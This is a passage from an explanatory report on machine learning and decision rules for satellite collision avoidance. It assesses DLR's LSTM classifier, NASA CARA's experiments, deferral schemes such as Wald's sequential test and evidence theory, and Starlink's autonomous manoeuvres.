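- the miss distance and its radial, along-track and normal components
- the other object's radial and along-track uncertainty

The software then caps every input except the time to TCA at three standard deviations above its average. It also raises any Pc below 1e-6 to 1e-6, so events at 1e-9 and 1e-7 have the same Pc input. After taking the logarithm of Pc and maximum Pc, it rescales all ten inputs to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no input dominates just because of its units.

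The LSTM layer has 100 units, each with its own memory value. When a CDM comes in, each unit computes three "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. They set how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new message to add, and how much of the result to pass on. After the third CDM, a last neuron multiplies the 100 outputs by their weights, adds them up to a total z, and converts z into a score:

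score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of 2 gives 0.88. High scores become a go and low scores a no-go.

The examples came from a simulation of 8,000 events, half of them passes within 50 metres and half misses of 50 to 500 metres. Twenty-five simulated ground sensors tracked the objects. Each tracking session produced 120 radar measurements, one per second, with a typical error of 15 metres. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that corrects an orbit estimate as new measurements arrive, supplied an updated orbit and a new CDM every four to ten hours. At 1.5 days before TCA, some of the passes within 50 metres had a predicted miss distance well above 50 metres, so the network could not classify every event correctly from that distance alone.

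Ravi and colleagues trained the network on 6,400 of these events and tested it on the other 1,600. A network of this size has about 44,500 weights, or seven for every training event, which is enough to memorize many of the answers. To discourage this, they switched off a random 20% of the units at each training step. Memorizing does not seem to have been a problem, because precision was 0.84 on both sets and recall fell only from 0.95 in training to 0.93 in the test. The test events were not entirely new, because the researchers used all 8,000 events to choose settings such as the number of units. They chose so few settings this way that the effect is probably small.

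In 2023, Ravi and colleagues trained DLR's earlier models on the 200 events its analysts had labelled, using three methods. One was an LSTM. Another, k-nearest neighbours, gives a new event the most common answer among the most similar past events. The third, a support vector machine, looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. Models trained this way can at best reproduce the analysts' judgement, including its contradictions. A network trained on simulated outcomes could outperform the analysts, but only at predicting whether two objects will pass within 50 metres.

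### The network against six sets of rules

Ravi and colleagues ran their six rule sets, one for each analyst in the survey, on the same 1,600 test events. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two because half the events were dangerous.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.84 | 0.93 | 18% |
| Rules from Analyst 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 10% |
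| Rules from Analyst 2 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 14% |
| Rules from Analyst 3 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 7% |
| Rules from Analyst 4 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 7% |
| Rules from Analyst 5 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 6% |
| Rules from Analyst 6 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 6% |

The network found about 744 of the 800 dangerous passes and raised about 142 false alarms. Analyst 2's rules found about 408 and raised about 108 false alarms.

The network might have found more simply because it gives a go more readily. To check, one can discard some of its gos at random until its false alarm rate matches that of a rule set. Matching the 10% rate of Analyst 1's rules means discarding 44% of the gos, which lowers the network's recall to 0.53, still above the rules' 0.40. After the same adjustment, the network also beats the rules from Analysts 2, 3 and 4, ties with those from Analyst 6, and loses to those from Analyst 5, with a recall of 0.30 against 0.38.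 Raising the cut-off on the score should work better than discarding gos at random, so the network might beat all six rule sets, but Ravi and colleagues give results for only one cut-off.

The comparison also favoured the network because it had trained on thousands of events from the same simulation, with the same 50-metre label. The rules came from 30 altered real events, and each set reproduces its analyst's 30 decisions perfectly, which Ravi and colleagues admit is overfitting. The rules also serve a different purpose, since an analyst judges whether the risk justifies a manoeuvre, not whether the objects will pass within 50 metres.

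Analyst 2's rules did best of the six, probably because they rely most on distance. They give a go for any miss distance under 150 metres, and for one under a kilometre if any of the last three Pc values exceeded 1e-4. Analyst 6's only rule is a Pc threshold of 1e-3, and a lower threshold would have caught more of the dangerous passes. A simple cut-off on Pc or miss distance, tuned on the same 6,400 training events, would have been a fairer comparison, but Ravi and colleagues don't report one. Their result therefore shows that a model trained for this task outperforms rules written for a different task, but it doesn't show that a neural network is necessary.

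### Why the network hardly uses Pc

To find out which inputs mattered, Ravi and colleagues set one input at a time to its average value and measured how far the F1 score fell from 0.88. The score fell most for radial and normal separation and barely changed for Pc.

Ravi and colleagues see this as promising, because the label depends on distance and the network relies mainly on distance. But the label leaves out much of what makes Pc useful. It rates a 10-metre pass between two small satellites as equally dangerous to one between two large rocket stages, although only the rocket stages might touch. Training on a fixed distance therefore doesn't teach a model to account for the size of the objects.

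The test also understates how much Pc matters. Maximum Pc, K, miss distance and the uncertainties together contain much of the same information, so the network can largely make up for the loss of any one of them. Removing all the inputs related to Pc at once would have been more informative.

The network's reliance on distance may help explain why it agrees poorly with the analysts. The published precision and recall imply that it chose go for eight of the 30 survey events. The table compares these eight with each analyst's go decisions, and the chance column shows the expected overlap if the network had selected eight events at random.

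| Analyst | Analyst's gos | Also a go from the network | Expected by chance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 11 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.22 |

The network's overlap with each of the six analysts is above chance, but never by much. Even the best match, with Analyst 4, would occur by chance about one time in eleven. But the analysts disagree with each other about as much as the network disagrees with them. By the same measure, Analysts 4 and 5 score 0.63, Analysts 1 and 5 score 0.18, and Analysts 1 and 6 score zero.

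Ravi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different training data and criteria. The enlarged hard-body radii in the survey events probably contributed too, since they raise Pc, which would alarm an analyst who starts from that number but would not affect a network that relies on separation.

### From a balanced test to real operations

In the simulation, half of the events are dangerous. If only one in 10,000 were, then out of a million events the network would find 93 of the 100 dangerous ones and raise about 177,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, would fall from 84% to about 0.05%.

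That figure is a little unfair to the network if "dangerous" means a real collision, because the network was trained to find passes within 50 metres. For objects with a combined radius of 10 metres, such passes should be about 25 times as common as collisions. If a million events include 2,500 such passes, precision is about 1.3%.

The score needs the same correction. In the simulation, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the objects will pass within 50 metres, provided the network's scores are calibrated there. If only one event in 400 is such a pass, the same score means a chance of about 2%, and the score would have to reach 0.9975 for the chance to be even.

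A classifier with low precision can still be useful. An operator who manoeuvres at a Pc of exactly 1e-4 already accepts 10,000 manoeuvres for each collision avoided, and a precision of 0.05% means about 1,900. The larger problem is the number of go decisions. Ravi and colleagues cite an estimate of at least two actionable alerts per satellite per week. If the network gave an unnecessary go for 18% of them, each satellite would make about 18 needless manoeuvres a year. By comparison, Hejduk and Snow found that NASA satellites had between 1.1 and 7.8 events a year with a Pc above 1e-4, depending on altitude.

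All these figures assume that the simulated error rates carry over to real events. The false alarm rate might well be lower in practice, because most real conjunctions are easy to dismiss. It might also be higher, because the simulation included no unexpected forces and supplied new measurements every seven hours on average. In the ESA archive that Metz and colleagues studied, only 49% of the CDMs contained new data on the debris. Unexpected forces and less frequent measurements could also reduce recall.

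The correction also can't be applied to events that an operator has already selected by Pc. If every event in a group has a well-calculated Pc of 1e-4, that value already reflects most of the network's input data, so the network has little other information to distinguish the events. It could still help if the covariances had systematic errors that were visible in the sequence of messages. However, the network has little chance to learn such patterns from the simulation, because the simulated covariances come from a filter that suits the simulated motion.

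The published results also don't show how well the network performs near the threshold. Many of the simulated misses already had a very low Pc 1.5 days before TCA, so the false alarms probably come mostly from the others. If half of the 800 misses in the test caused no false alarms, the false-alarm rate among the other half would be 35%, about twice the average.

In a later thesis, presented in December 2025, Cozzolino varied the errors that this simulation holds fixed. His program, COLGen, first creates an encounter whose geometry is known exactly, then adds an error to imitate the inaccuracy of a CDM. He generated five sets of encounters, each with a different kind of error, and trained a separate multi-layer perceptron on each set. This type of network is simpler than an LSTM and has no memory. DLR keeps the full thesis internal, and the public abstract describes the results as promising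 but gives no scores. The most useful comparison would be to test each network on the kinds of error it was not trained on, because an operator never knows exactly which errors the next CDM contains.

A newer classifier uses real messages, and its precision also depends on how common dangerous events are. *Early Prediction of Satellite Collision Probability Using a Hybrid TCN-Transformer Model* (2026) counts a Pc of 1e-6 or more in the next message as risky. On whole events, the model raised 13 correct alarms and five false ones, a precision of 72%, but 12% of the test events were risky, compared with 3.4% of ESA's archive. At ESA's rate, the same recall and false alarm rate would give a precision of about 40%. The paper also scores every step from one message to the next. On that test, the model found 130 of 153 risky messages and raised 52 false alarms among the 886 others, a false alarm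 rate of 6%, compared with 4% for whole events.

### Fuzzy logic for cases near the threshold

CARA, NASA's conjunction assessment programme, started with real records. Its 2025 review, by Mashiku and colleagues, covers several years of experiments with about 450,000 historical cases from 2015 to 2018 and some simulated ones.

One of the methods, fuzzy inference, was meant for borderline events. An ordinary rule puts Pc values of 9e-5 and 1.1e-4 on opposite sides of the threshold, while a fuzzy rule treats both as partly "low" and partly "high", in nearly the same proportions. The system applies several if-then rules to these partial categories, such as "if the miss distance is small and Pc is high, the event is unsafe", and combines the results into a number between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). This number therefore changes gradually as an event crosses a threshold.

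*Predicting Satellite Close Approaches Using Statistical Parameters* (Mashiku, Frueh and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype whose inputs are miss distance, Pc and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. An event with a large miss distance and a low Pc scored 0.837, and one with a small miss distance and a high Pc scored 0.195. Both scores are right, but both events are easy to classify. Neither the 2019 paper nor the review gives a result for the kind of event the method was meant to help with. An operator would still need to choose a cut-off score, and events near it would again be borderline.

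The Kullback-Leibler divergence had no effect on the output. The researchers had given it a large weight because it seemed to separate safe from unsafe events well, but it compared the uncertainty of one object with that of the other, which is little help in predicting whether they will collide. The review also found that many other combinations of inputs gave counterintuitive results, and concluded that the method was too unreliable and too hard to explain for operational use.

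### High scores against a label made from Pc

The highest figure in the review is 0.9995, the share of events that a support vector machine correctly classified as safe or unsafe from Pc alone. In the 2019 paper, the correct answers came from Monte Carlo simulations, which draw many random positions for both objects and count how often they collide. This gives another Pc, which the researchers converted into "safe" or "unsafe". A score near 1 therefore shows that one calculation of Pc agrees with another, but it is little evidence about actual collisions.

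The angle between the two orbits alone scored 0.87, which is surprising because that angle does not indicate whether two objects will meet. The way the data were simulated may explain the score. The review describes 3,998 cases that the researchers generated from only eight original encounters by varying the positions and uncertainties of each about 500 times. If the scored data included such cases, the angle would have identified the original encounter, and therefore the answer that its variants usually had.

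The same doubt applies to the neural networks. Mashiku and colleagues split 1,000 simulated cases into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Unless they kept all variants of an encounter in the same subset, the test cases were close copies of training cases. The networks' best result, a correlation of 0.96 between output and correct answer, came from using Pc, the orbit angle and the Mahalanobis distance, which is the miss distance measured in standard deviations. With Pc alone, the correlation was 0.93.

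The review takes this as evidence for using several quantities, as operators do. That may be good practice, but the experiment does little to support it. According to Mashiku and colleagues, Pc thresholds alone determined the correct answers, so a single comparison with the right threshold would have scored perfectly. The network with only Pc as input scored lower than that because of how it trained, and the researchers suspected overfitting.

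On another task, a small network found every event with a Pc above 1e-8, a boundary ten thousand times lower than the usual reaction threshold. Its overall accuracy was 94.4%. The review calls the gain over ordinary Pc thresholds "extremely marginal".

### Twenty-seven high-risk events

CARA's most advanced model was also an LSTM, but it predicted the miss distance instead of a decision. When Mashiku and colleagues restricted the data to approaches within 5 kilometres, 782 events remained, most with fewer than four CDMs. Only 27 were high-risk. Even a model that found all 27 could plausibly have a true recall of only 90%, so a test on these events could not show that the model was safe.

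The model made its predictions about 1.8 days before TCA, and they were off by 211 metres on average and 2,480 metres at worst. An error of 211 metres can reverse a decision. With a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a position uncertainty σ of 200 metres, a predicted miss of 500 metres gives a Pc of 5.5e-5. Pc rises to 4.4e-4 if the miss is 211 metres shorter and falls to 2.3e-6 if it is 211 metres longer. The review doesn't give the error for a baseline that assumes the latest miss distance will stay the same.

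The model predicted best when the miss distance had been steady from one CDM to the next and worst when it had jumped, which is one of the kinds of event that analysts also find difficult. Mashiku and colleagues generated several cases from one original encounter and found that even these often developed in completely different ways.

Mashiku and colleagues conclude in their review that fully automated decisions by such models are "not currently viable" for operational risk assessment. They state more bluntly in the abstract that the solutions tried so far "have not shown promise for applicability in risk assessment". The researchers also point out that no data set with real collisions exists, let alone one large enough to train a network, and that operators had already moved their satellites out of the way in many of the closest encounters.

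Some of CARA's difficulties came from its choice of models and data, and other researchers might avoid them, for example by using better labels and a stricter split between training and test events. Other difficulties would remain with any model, because future tracking depends partly on which objects the sensors observe, and planned manoeuvres may not appear in the data at all. According to the review, more sophisticated models also had less data, because each refinement excluded more events.

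### Sorting events for the analyst

Mashiku and colleagues think such models are better used to pick out the events that deserve an analyst's attention. One of their small networks did something similar by flagging events whose miss distance was likely to be unstable. Its accuracy was 85.8%, and it found 85% of those events. Few tracking observations and a low Mahalanobis distance were among the warning signs. An analyst could use such a flag even if the model could not predict whether the objects would collide.

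The 2026 TCN-Transformer paper presents its model as an additional layer of decision support, mainly for satellites with electric engines, whose weak thrust makes avoidance manoeuvres slow. *Satellite Trajectory Optimization via Proximal Policy Optimization for Space Debris Avoidance* (2026) similarly notes in its survey of earlier work that models of this kind help operators but do not replace human oversight.

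How safe this is depends on what happens to the events the model does not pick. If the model only ranks the events and analysts still review them all, a false alarm takes some of their time, and they reach a missed event later than they should. If the model removes events from the list, wrongly removing one has the same consequences as a wrong no-go, because nobody will look at that event again.

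Ravi and colleagues suggest using their rule sets in this second way, to remove events that are unlikely to become critical, but their own test is evidence against this. The rules rarely give a go without good reason, but they missed between 49% and 72% of the dangerous passes, and a filter that removed every no-go would have hidden all of these from the analyst. The LSTM would be a better filter. In the simulation, it would have removed about 82% of the safe events and only 56 of the 800 dangerous ones (7%).

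## How can a system wait, ask for more data or hand a case to a person?

A classifier that must label every event go or no-go has to guess when the data are not yet sufficient to decide. For borderline events, better data often arrive within about a day. In the earlier forecasting example, an event with a probability of collision (Pc) of 1.2e-4 had only about a 24% chance of ending above 1e-4 after further tracking cut the position uncertainty σ from 500 to 200 metres.

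If the update arrives before the deadline, an operator who waits for it and moves the satellite only if the new Pc is above 1e-4 would avoid about three in four of the manoeuvres that acting at once every time would involve. By the simplified formula, about 6% of the original collision risk would remain, or about 8 in a million, so waiting would add very little risk.

A system can wait, request more tracking or pass a case to a person only if it has a third option besides go and no-go, which engineers call deferral.

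### Two thresholds instead of one

The simplest deferral rule has two thresholds. The software returns a go above the upper one and a no-go below the lower one, and it defers everything in between.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that Pc will end above 1e-4 for each of ten invented events. It gives 25%, 45%, 70% and 95% for the four events that turn out to be dangerous, and 2%, 5%, 12%, 35%, 55% and 75% for the six that turn out to be safe.

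| Deferral band | Events deferred | Missed conjunctions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (one threshold at 50%) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% to 60% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% to 80% | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% to 90% | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Widening the band to 20–80% removes all four automated errors, but an analyst then has to review six events out of ten. Widening it further only adds reviews, since no errors remain. The band need not be symmetrical. An operator who minds a missed conjunction far more than a false alarm might choose 20–60%, which misses no conjunctions and needs only four reviews.

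The table includes only the software's errors. If analysts decide one in four deferred events wrongly, the 20–80% band still leaves 1.5 errors on average. The 10–90% band leaves 1.75, because it also defers an event that the software had right. The one-in-four rate is invented, but analysts disagree so widely on borderline events that an operator can't assume they will decide deferred cases correctly.

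### Choosing the limits from error rates

In *Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Space Object Conjunction Assessment*, Carpenter and Markley derive the two limits from the error rates an operator will accept. They start from the problem that a single threshold, with a fixed number of observations, can control the rate of false alarms or the rate of missed conjunctions, but not both. Abraham Wald's sequential test can aim at both because it doesn't fix the number of observations in advance.

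The test compares how well the tracking data fit a safe pass with how well they fit a collision. For conjunctions, the comparison reduces to

Λ = [(1 − Pc) / Pc] · [P₀ / (1 − P₀)]

where P₀ is the base rate, the chance of a collision before anyone has tracked this particular encounter. A large Λ favours safety. Carpenter, Markley and Gold (2013), in *Wald Sequential Probability Ratio Test for Analysis of Orbital Conjunction Data*, had found this ratio for normally distributed errors, and Carpenter and Markley show that it holds however one computes the probability density behind Pc. The operator sets a target false alarm rate f and a target missed-conjunction rate m, and then follows three rules:

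- manoeuvre if Λ ≤ f / (1 − m)
- dismiss the event if Λ ≥ (1 − f) / m
- otherwise, seek another observation

With a base rate of one in a million and both targets at 1%, the operator manoeuvres if Pc is above about 1e-4 and dismisses the event if Pc is below about 1e-8. The upper limit matches the usual reaction threshold, but an event with a Pc of 1e-5 now stays open instead of counting as safe.

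This also helps with dilution. For a hard-body radius of 10 metres and equal uncertainty in both directions, σ would have to exceed about 70 kilometres before poor tracking alone could push Pc below 1e-8, so most diluted events would stay open.

The limits depend heavily on the base rate, P₀. If P₀ is ten times higher, both limits rise tenfold, to 1e-3 and 1e-7. Carpenter and Markley concede that nobody can know the true base rate and suggest estimating it from the density of debris. Their derivation assumes that no random forces disturb the orbits, an assumption that a solar storm would violate. Wald proved that the test always reaches a decision given enough observations, but a conjunction has a deadline and often supplies fewer than ten messages.

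### Forecasts with a spread

A system can defer sensibly only if it can estimate how uncertain its forecast is. An ordinary neural network returns one answer from one fixed set of weights, whereas a Bayesian neural network treats the weights as uncertain. It makes forecasts with many slightly different sets of weights that all fit the training data, and uses the spread of those forecasts as a measure of uncertainty.

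Computing that spread exactly is impractical for a large network, so a common shortcut is Monte Carlo dropout. The software switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, as in the training of DLR's network, but also does this when forecasting. Running the same messages through the network many times therefore gives slightly different forecasts. If 12 of 50 forecasts put the final Pc above 1e-4, the estimated chance is 24%, which a two-threshold rule can use.

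The network in *Towards Automated Satellite Conjunction Management with Bayesian Deep Learning* uses this method to forecast all 52 quantities in the next conjunction data message (CDM), including its arrival time. It can then use this forecast as input to predict the following message, and repeat the process up to the time of closest approach (TCA). The researchers preferred forecasting messages to producing a verdict directly because operators can compute Pc from a forecast message with their usual tools but can't trace a verdict back to physical quantities.

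With every quantity scaled to the same spread, a baseline that repeats the last message had a mean squared error of 0.243. The network's error was 0.175 with one run and 0.142 with the average of 50 runs. That is a clear gain in the average forecast, but the error covers all 52 quantities, many of which matter little for Pc. One of these is the message's timing, which a copy of the last message always gets wrong.

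A deferral rule depends more on the spread than on the average. If the spread is too narrow, the software will fail to defer events it should defer. The researchers didn't test whether the spread was calibrated, nor did they test any go/no-go decisions.

Catulo, Soares and Guimarães (2023), in *Predicting the Probability of Collision of a Satellite with Space Debris*, tried a much smaller model, a hidden Markov model that uses only the sequence of Pc values. It assumes that an event moves between unseen states and that the next state depends only on the current one. They report that it beats the naive baseline on some measures and that its uncertainty estimates reflect the accuracy of its forecasts.

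### Will another message arrive in time?

Waiting is pointless if nothing more will arrive. Caldas, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Conjunction Data Messages for Space Collision Avoidance behave as a Poisson Process*, estimate the chance of another CDM before a deadline, which they set at 1.3 days before TCA. They assume that messages for an event arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per day. With t days left until the deadline, the chance of at least one more is

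P(another message) = 1 − exp(−λt)

If the last message came two days before TCA, t is 0.7. The chance is 88% at three messages a day and 75% at two.

The message rate λ is hard to estimate for an event that has produced only a few messages. Caldas and colleagues start from the range of rates seen across thousands of earlier events and adjust it with each new gap between messages. The estimate for an event with three messages therefore stays close to the rates typical of earlier events, while the estimate for one with fifteen depends mostly on that event's own messages.

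They tested the model on 50,523 events. Its typical error (root mean square) in predicting when the next message would arrive was 6 hours, against 10.5 hours for a baseline that repeats the last gap. They also grouped events by the predicted chance of another message before the deadline and counted how many received one:

| Predicted chance | Share that received a message |
|---|---|
| 70–75% | 76% |
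| 75–80% | 84% |
| 80–85% | 90% |
| 85–90% | 94% |
| 90–95% | 97% |
| 95–100% | 100% |

The model ranks events correctly but underestimates the chance of another message in nearly every group. One likely reason is that screening runs on a schedule, so messages arrive more regularly than the model assumes. Caldas and colleagues also doubt this assumption and add that some messages may never reach the operator. They consider underestimation the safer error, and they are right, because an operator who trusts the model will rarely wait for a message that doesn't come.

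However, only 49% of the CDMs in ESA's archive had new data on the debris. If each message independently has a 49% chance of including such data, the 88% above falls to 64%. An operator waiting for a better debris orbit needs the lower figure.

### Asking for more tracking

An operator can also pay for extra observations, but gathering and processing them can take days, so the operator has to request them early. Olson, Reid and colleagues, in *Contextual Predictive Model for Early Identification of High-Covariance Conjunctions*, describe a 2024 model from the US company Slingshot Aerospace that selects which objects to track. They all work for Slingshot, which sells tracking and conjunction services and so has an interest in the result.

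Five days before TCA, the model predicts whether the largest position uncertainty will still exceed 1 kilometre one day before TCA. With a hard-body radius of 10 metres and a σ of 1 kilometre in both directions, Pc can't exceed 5e-5 whatever the predicted miss distance. Software that uses only Pc would return a no-go for every such event, so it is better to request tracking.

The data came from the OneWeb communications satellites and covered about 590,000 events. The researchers trained the model on data from June to November 2023 and tested it on data from January to June 2024, which is a fairer split than a random one. The model uses the current uncertainty, the number of observations, and the object's size, type and orbit. The table compares it with a version that uses only the first two. "Found" is the share of high-uncertainty objects on the day's list, and "wasted" is the number of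 requests for objects that routine tracking would have resolved.

| Requests a day | Found, two inputs | Found, full model | Wasted, two inputs | Wasted, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.1% | 11.3% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 19.8% | 21.7% | 10.5 | 7.7 |
| 80 | 38.3% | 41.2% | 22.8 | 18.5 |
| 160 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 55.1 | 51.5 |

The limit of 20 objects a day matters far more than the model. The figures imply about 150 high-uncertainty objects a day, so even a perfect list could cover only 13% of them.

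Some of the requests counted as wasted may not have been. When a series of messages stopped early, perhaps because somebody had manoeuvred, Olson and colleagues counted the event as needing no tracking. With those events removed, the full model wasted 0.4 requests out of 20, and choosing the objects with the largest current uncertainty wasted 0.6, so an operator with a small budget could use that simpler rule with almost no loss.

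The study also doesn't measure how much the extra observations would have reduced the uncertainty, or whether they would have changed any decision. Because the model predicts uncertainty rather than danger, some requests may be for observations of objects that will pass many kilometres away.

### Sorting events by the evidence

Unlike the methods so far, which treat doubt as a probability, evidence theory keeps doubt separate. Ravi and colleagues used it to merge analysts' decisions. For a claim such as "Pc is above 1e-4", belief is the weight of evidence that fully supports the claim, and plausibility is the weight of evidence that does not rule it out. A wide gap between the two means the evidence is poor or contradictory.

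Sánchez, Vasile and Minisci (2020), in *On the Use of Machine Learning and Evidence Theory*, describe a case where two tracking sources disagree, one giving a collision probability of 0.99 and the other 1e-55. Merging them into a single wide covariance gives 2.4e-4, which was below NASA's threshold at the time (4.4e-4), even though a collision is almost certain according to one source. Their system keeps the two sources separate and recommends either manoeuvring or preparing to manoeuvre, depending on the time left.

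It has five classes: manoeuvre, prepare a manoeuvre, follow the event, low risk, and do not manoeuvre. "Follow the event" is the deferral class, and it is available only until two days before TCA. Any event still in it then is reclassified as a manoeuvre if the plausibility of a Pc above 4.4e-4 is at least 0.5, and as a no-go otherwise.

Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues (2024), in *Treatment of Epistemic Uncertainty in Conjunction Analysis with Dempster-Shafer Theory*, revised the scheme with co-authors from ESA and the French space agency CNES. They treat an event's successive CDMs as the evidence and give later messages more weight. Few messages mean a wide margin around each quantity. The margin on its cumulative distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, is

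ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of messages and 1 − δ is the confidence level. At the 50% level they used, ε is 0.37 for five messages and 0.23 for thirteen. The software then computes Pc for many combinations of values within these margins, which gives the belief and the plausibility that Pc is at least 1e-4.

| Time to TCA | Low plausibility | High plausibility, small gap | High plausibility, wide gap |
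|---|---|---|---|
| over 5 days | get more data | get more data | get more data |
| 3 to 5 days | no action yet | prepare a manoeuvre | get more data |
| 3 days or less | no action | manoeuvre | manoeuvre recommended |

The researchers compared the scheme with real decisions by ESA and CNES. In one event, Pc started just below the threshold and rose. The scheme first called for no action but, 2.5 days before TCA, switched to a manoeuvre, and ESA did manoeuvre. In another, Pc stayed low, and both the scheme's output and the real decision were to take no action. Overall, they found the scheme more conservative than ESA's practice.

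That is not surprising, because "high" plausibility can mean that a single combination of values out of 32 supports a dangerous Pc. The scheme also stops deferring three days before TCA, while the organisations in the 2025 survey waited until 12 to 48 hours before it. The comparison is also a weak test, because Sanchez and colleagues chose the limit for a "wide" gap so that it would separate the events they then used as examples. They had hardly any events known to need a manoeuvre on which to tune it. Hejduk and Snow complain that many proposed replacements for Pc stop at theory. This one has gone further than most, but only with four real events.

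Learned models have had trouble identifying the deferral class, "follow". In the 2020 paper, a random forest reached 100% accuracy on invented encounters, but its inputs were the same five numbers that defined the classes. A neural network that worked from the raw position data instead had 96% accuracy with one tracking source, but it found only 48% of the "follow" events. With two sources it found 41%. "Follow" events made up 3% of the test set, so the network could miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

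### The price of waiting

A satellite that waits before manoeuvring uses more fuel than one that manoeuvres early. In *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (2025), Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues trained software to weigh this extra fuel against the value of better data. A Markov decision process describes a problem as a series of steps. At each step, the software picks an action based on the system's current state, and the next state depends partly on chance.

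Here the steps are up to 21 successive CDMs. The state consists of the miss distance, the debris's along-track uncertainty and whether the satellite has already moved. The only actions are to delay or to manoeuvre. Both quantities change randomly from one message to the next, in a pattern fitted to ESA's archive. The software tries to minimise

cost = η · fuel + (1 − η) · risk

where the risk term is 1 if the final Pc is above the threshold and −1 if it is below. The weight η was 0.25 in the main test. A small neural network chooses the action, and training makes choices that led to low costs more likely.

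In their model, the satellite moves to a slightly different orbit and drifts further from its old position with each revolution. With twice as many revolutions, it needs half the change of speed, so the fuel required is roughly inversely proportional to the time left. In the example at the start of this section, an operator who waits until one day before TCA has a 24% chance of having to manoeuvre. A manoeuvre at that point needs twice the fuel of one at two days, so the expected use is 0.24 × 2, or about half that of acting at two days. It needs five times the fuel of one at five days, so the expected use is 0.24 × 5, or 1.2 times that of acting at five days. If the odds were already that clear five days before TCA, acting then would save fuel on average.

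Ferrara and colleagues compared their software with a rule that always decides 24 hours before TCA:

| Events | Policy | Total fuel | Fuel per manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | learned | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g |
| Simulated | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g |
| Historical | learned | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g |
| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g |

On the historical events, the learned policy used a third less fuel per manoeuvre than the 24-hour rule but more in total. Dividing total fuel by the average per manoeuvre gives about 225 manoeuvres for the policy and about 130 for the rule. The cost formula counts the fuel for these extra manoeuvres but not their other drawbacks, so an operator would probably prefer the 24-hour rule on these results.

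According to the abstract, the learned policy is at least as safe as the 24-hour rule on both historical and simulated events, but the paper gives no risk figures to support this for the historical ones. On the simulated events, both policies manoeuvred mostly when the risk was high. However, when Ferrara and colleagues varied η, the learned policy manoeuvred less often than the 24-hour rule in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones, whereas an operator would want the opposite.

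The risk term may be part of the problem, because it penalises a final Pc just above the threshold as heavily as one a hundred times higher. The state also leaves out the radial separation, which analysts rely on. The researchers suggest adding the full covariance and relative position.

### If nobody answers

A deferred case still needs a decision by the deadline. If the analyst is asleep or busy with other events, the software needs a default, and the sources disagree on what it should be. NASA presumes a miss when the evidence is poor. Carpenter and Markley suggest that it may be prudent to manoeuvre if their test is still undecided at the end, though this would raise the false alarm rate. The 2024 evidence-theory scheme also recommends a manoeuvre.

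Manoeuvring for every open case would be too expensive. In ESA's archive, 515 events ended with a Pc of at least 1e-6, but only 30 ended with at least 1e-4. An operator who deferred every case between those values and then manoeuvred whenever nobody answered could make 17 times as many manoeuvres as one who moved only at 1e-4 or above. Staying put for every open case would avoid that expense, but the operator would then take no action on events with a Pc just below the threshold and very poor tracking.

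A better default would depend on why the software deferred. If the data are good and Pc is merely close to 1e-4, the software can apply the ordinary threshold. If better tracking could lift a diluted Pc above the threshold, the case for moving is stronger. By Hejduk and Snow's count, such events are rare enough that most missions could tolerate the extra manoeuvres, even if nobody ever answered. The exception is an event so uncertain that only a very large manoeuvre would help.

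If the default is "go", the software would also have to prepare and screen a manoeuvre for every deferred event that might need one, and the analyst could then cancel it. Screening can take up to 16 hours, so an operator who must commit 24 hours before TCA has to submit the plan about 40 hours before TCA, when the analyst may still be deciding.

Operators should also count unanswered cases as automated decisions when they measure errors. Otherwise a system could lower its measured error rate by deferring more events than its analysts can review, even though its default action would still apply to the unreviewed events.

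## Which satellites already manoeuvre without human review?

SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre to avoid other objects without human approval. In its latest half-yearly report to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), SpaceX (2026) counts 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres by first-generation satellites and 142,015 by second-generation ones between December 2025 and May 2026, or more than 1,100 a day in total. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 190 hours of analysts' time every day.

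In slides for the FCC that Tesmanian quotes, SpaceX says its satellites assess risk and plan manoeuvres "without human input", while staff oversee the system and are on call for other operators. According to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*, planners also work several weeks ahead to keep satellites far from crewed stations, so the automatic system is only one of several layers of protection.

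### How a Starlink satellite decides

The most detailed public account is *Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations*, by Hejduk, Miller and other engineers at NASA, SpaceX and two other organisations. It describes the system as it worked in 2023.

The US military screens each satellite's planned path against its catalogue every eight hours. SpaceX asks for a very large screening volume, so the conjunction data messages (CDMs) also cover objects that would be dangerous only if the satellite changed course. SpaceX uploads these messages to the satellite, giving it a map of its surroundings.

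About every ten minutes, the on-board software updates the satellite's position and predicts its path for the next 48 hours. If the satellite will drift out of its assigned place in the constellation, the software plans a small correction. It then compares the planned path with the CDMs. If the risk from any object is too high, it changes the path and checks again until the risk is acceptable.

The software stops adjusting routine corrections 12 hours ahead, and after that only the collision avoidance part can change the plan. The satellite usually manoeuvres within about five hours of settling on a plan. Sometimes the new path leads to another conjunction more than 12 hours away, and SpaceX accepts that the satellite will have to move again.

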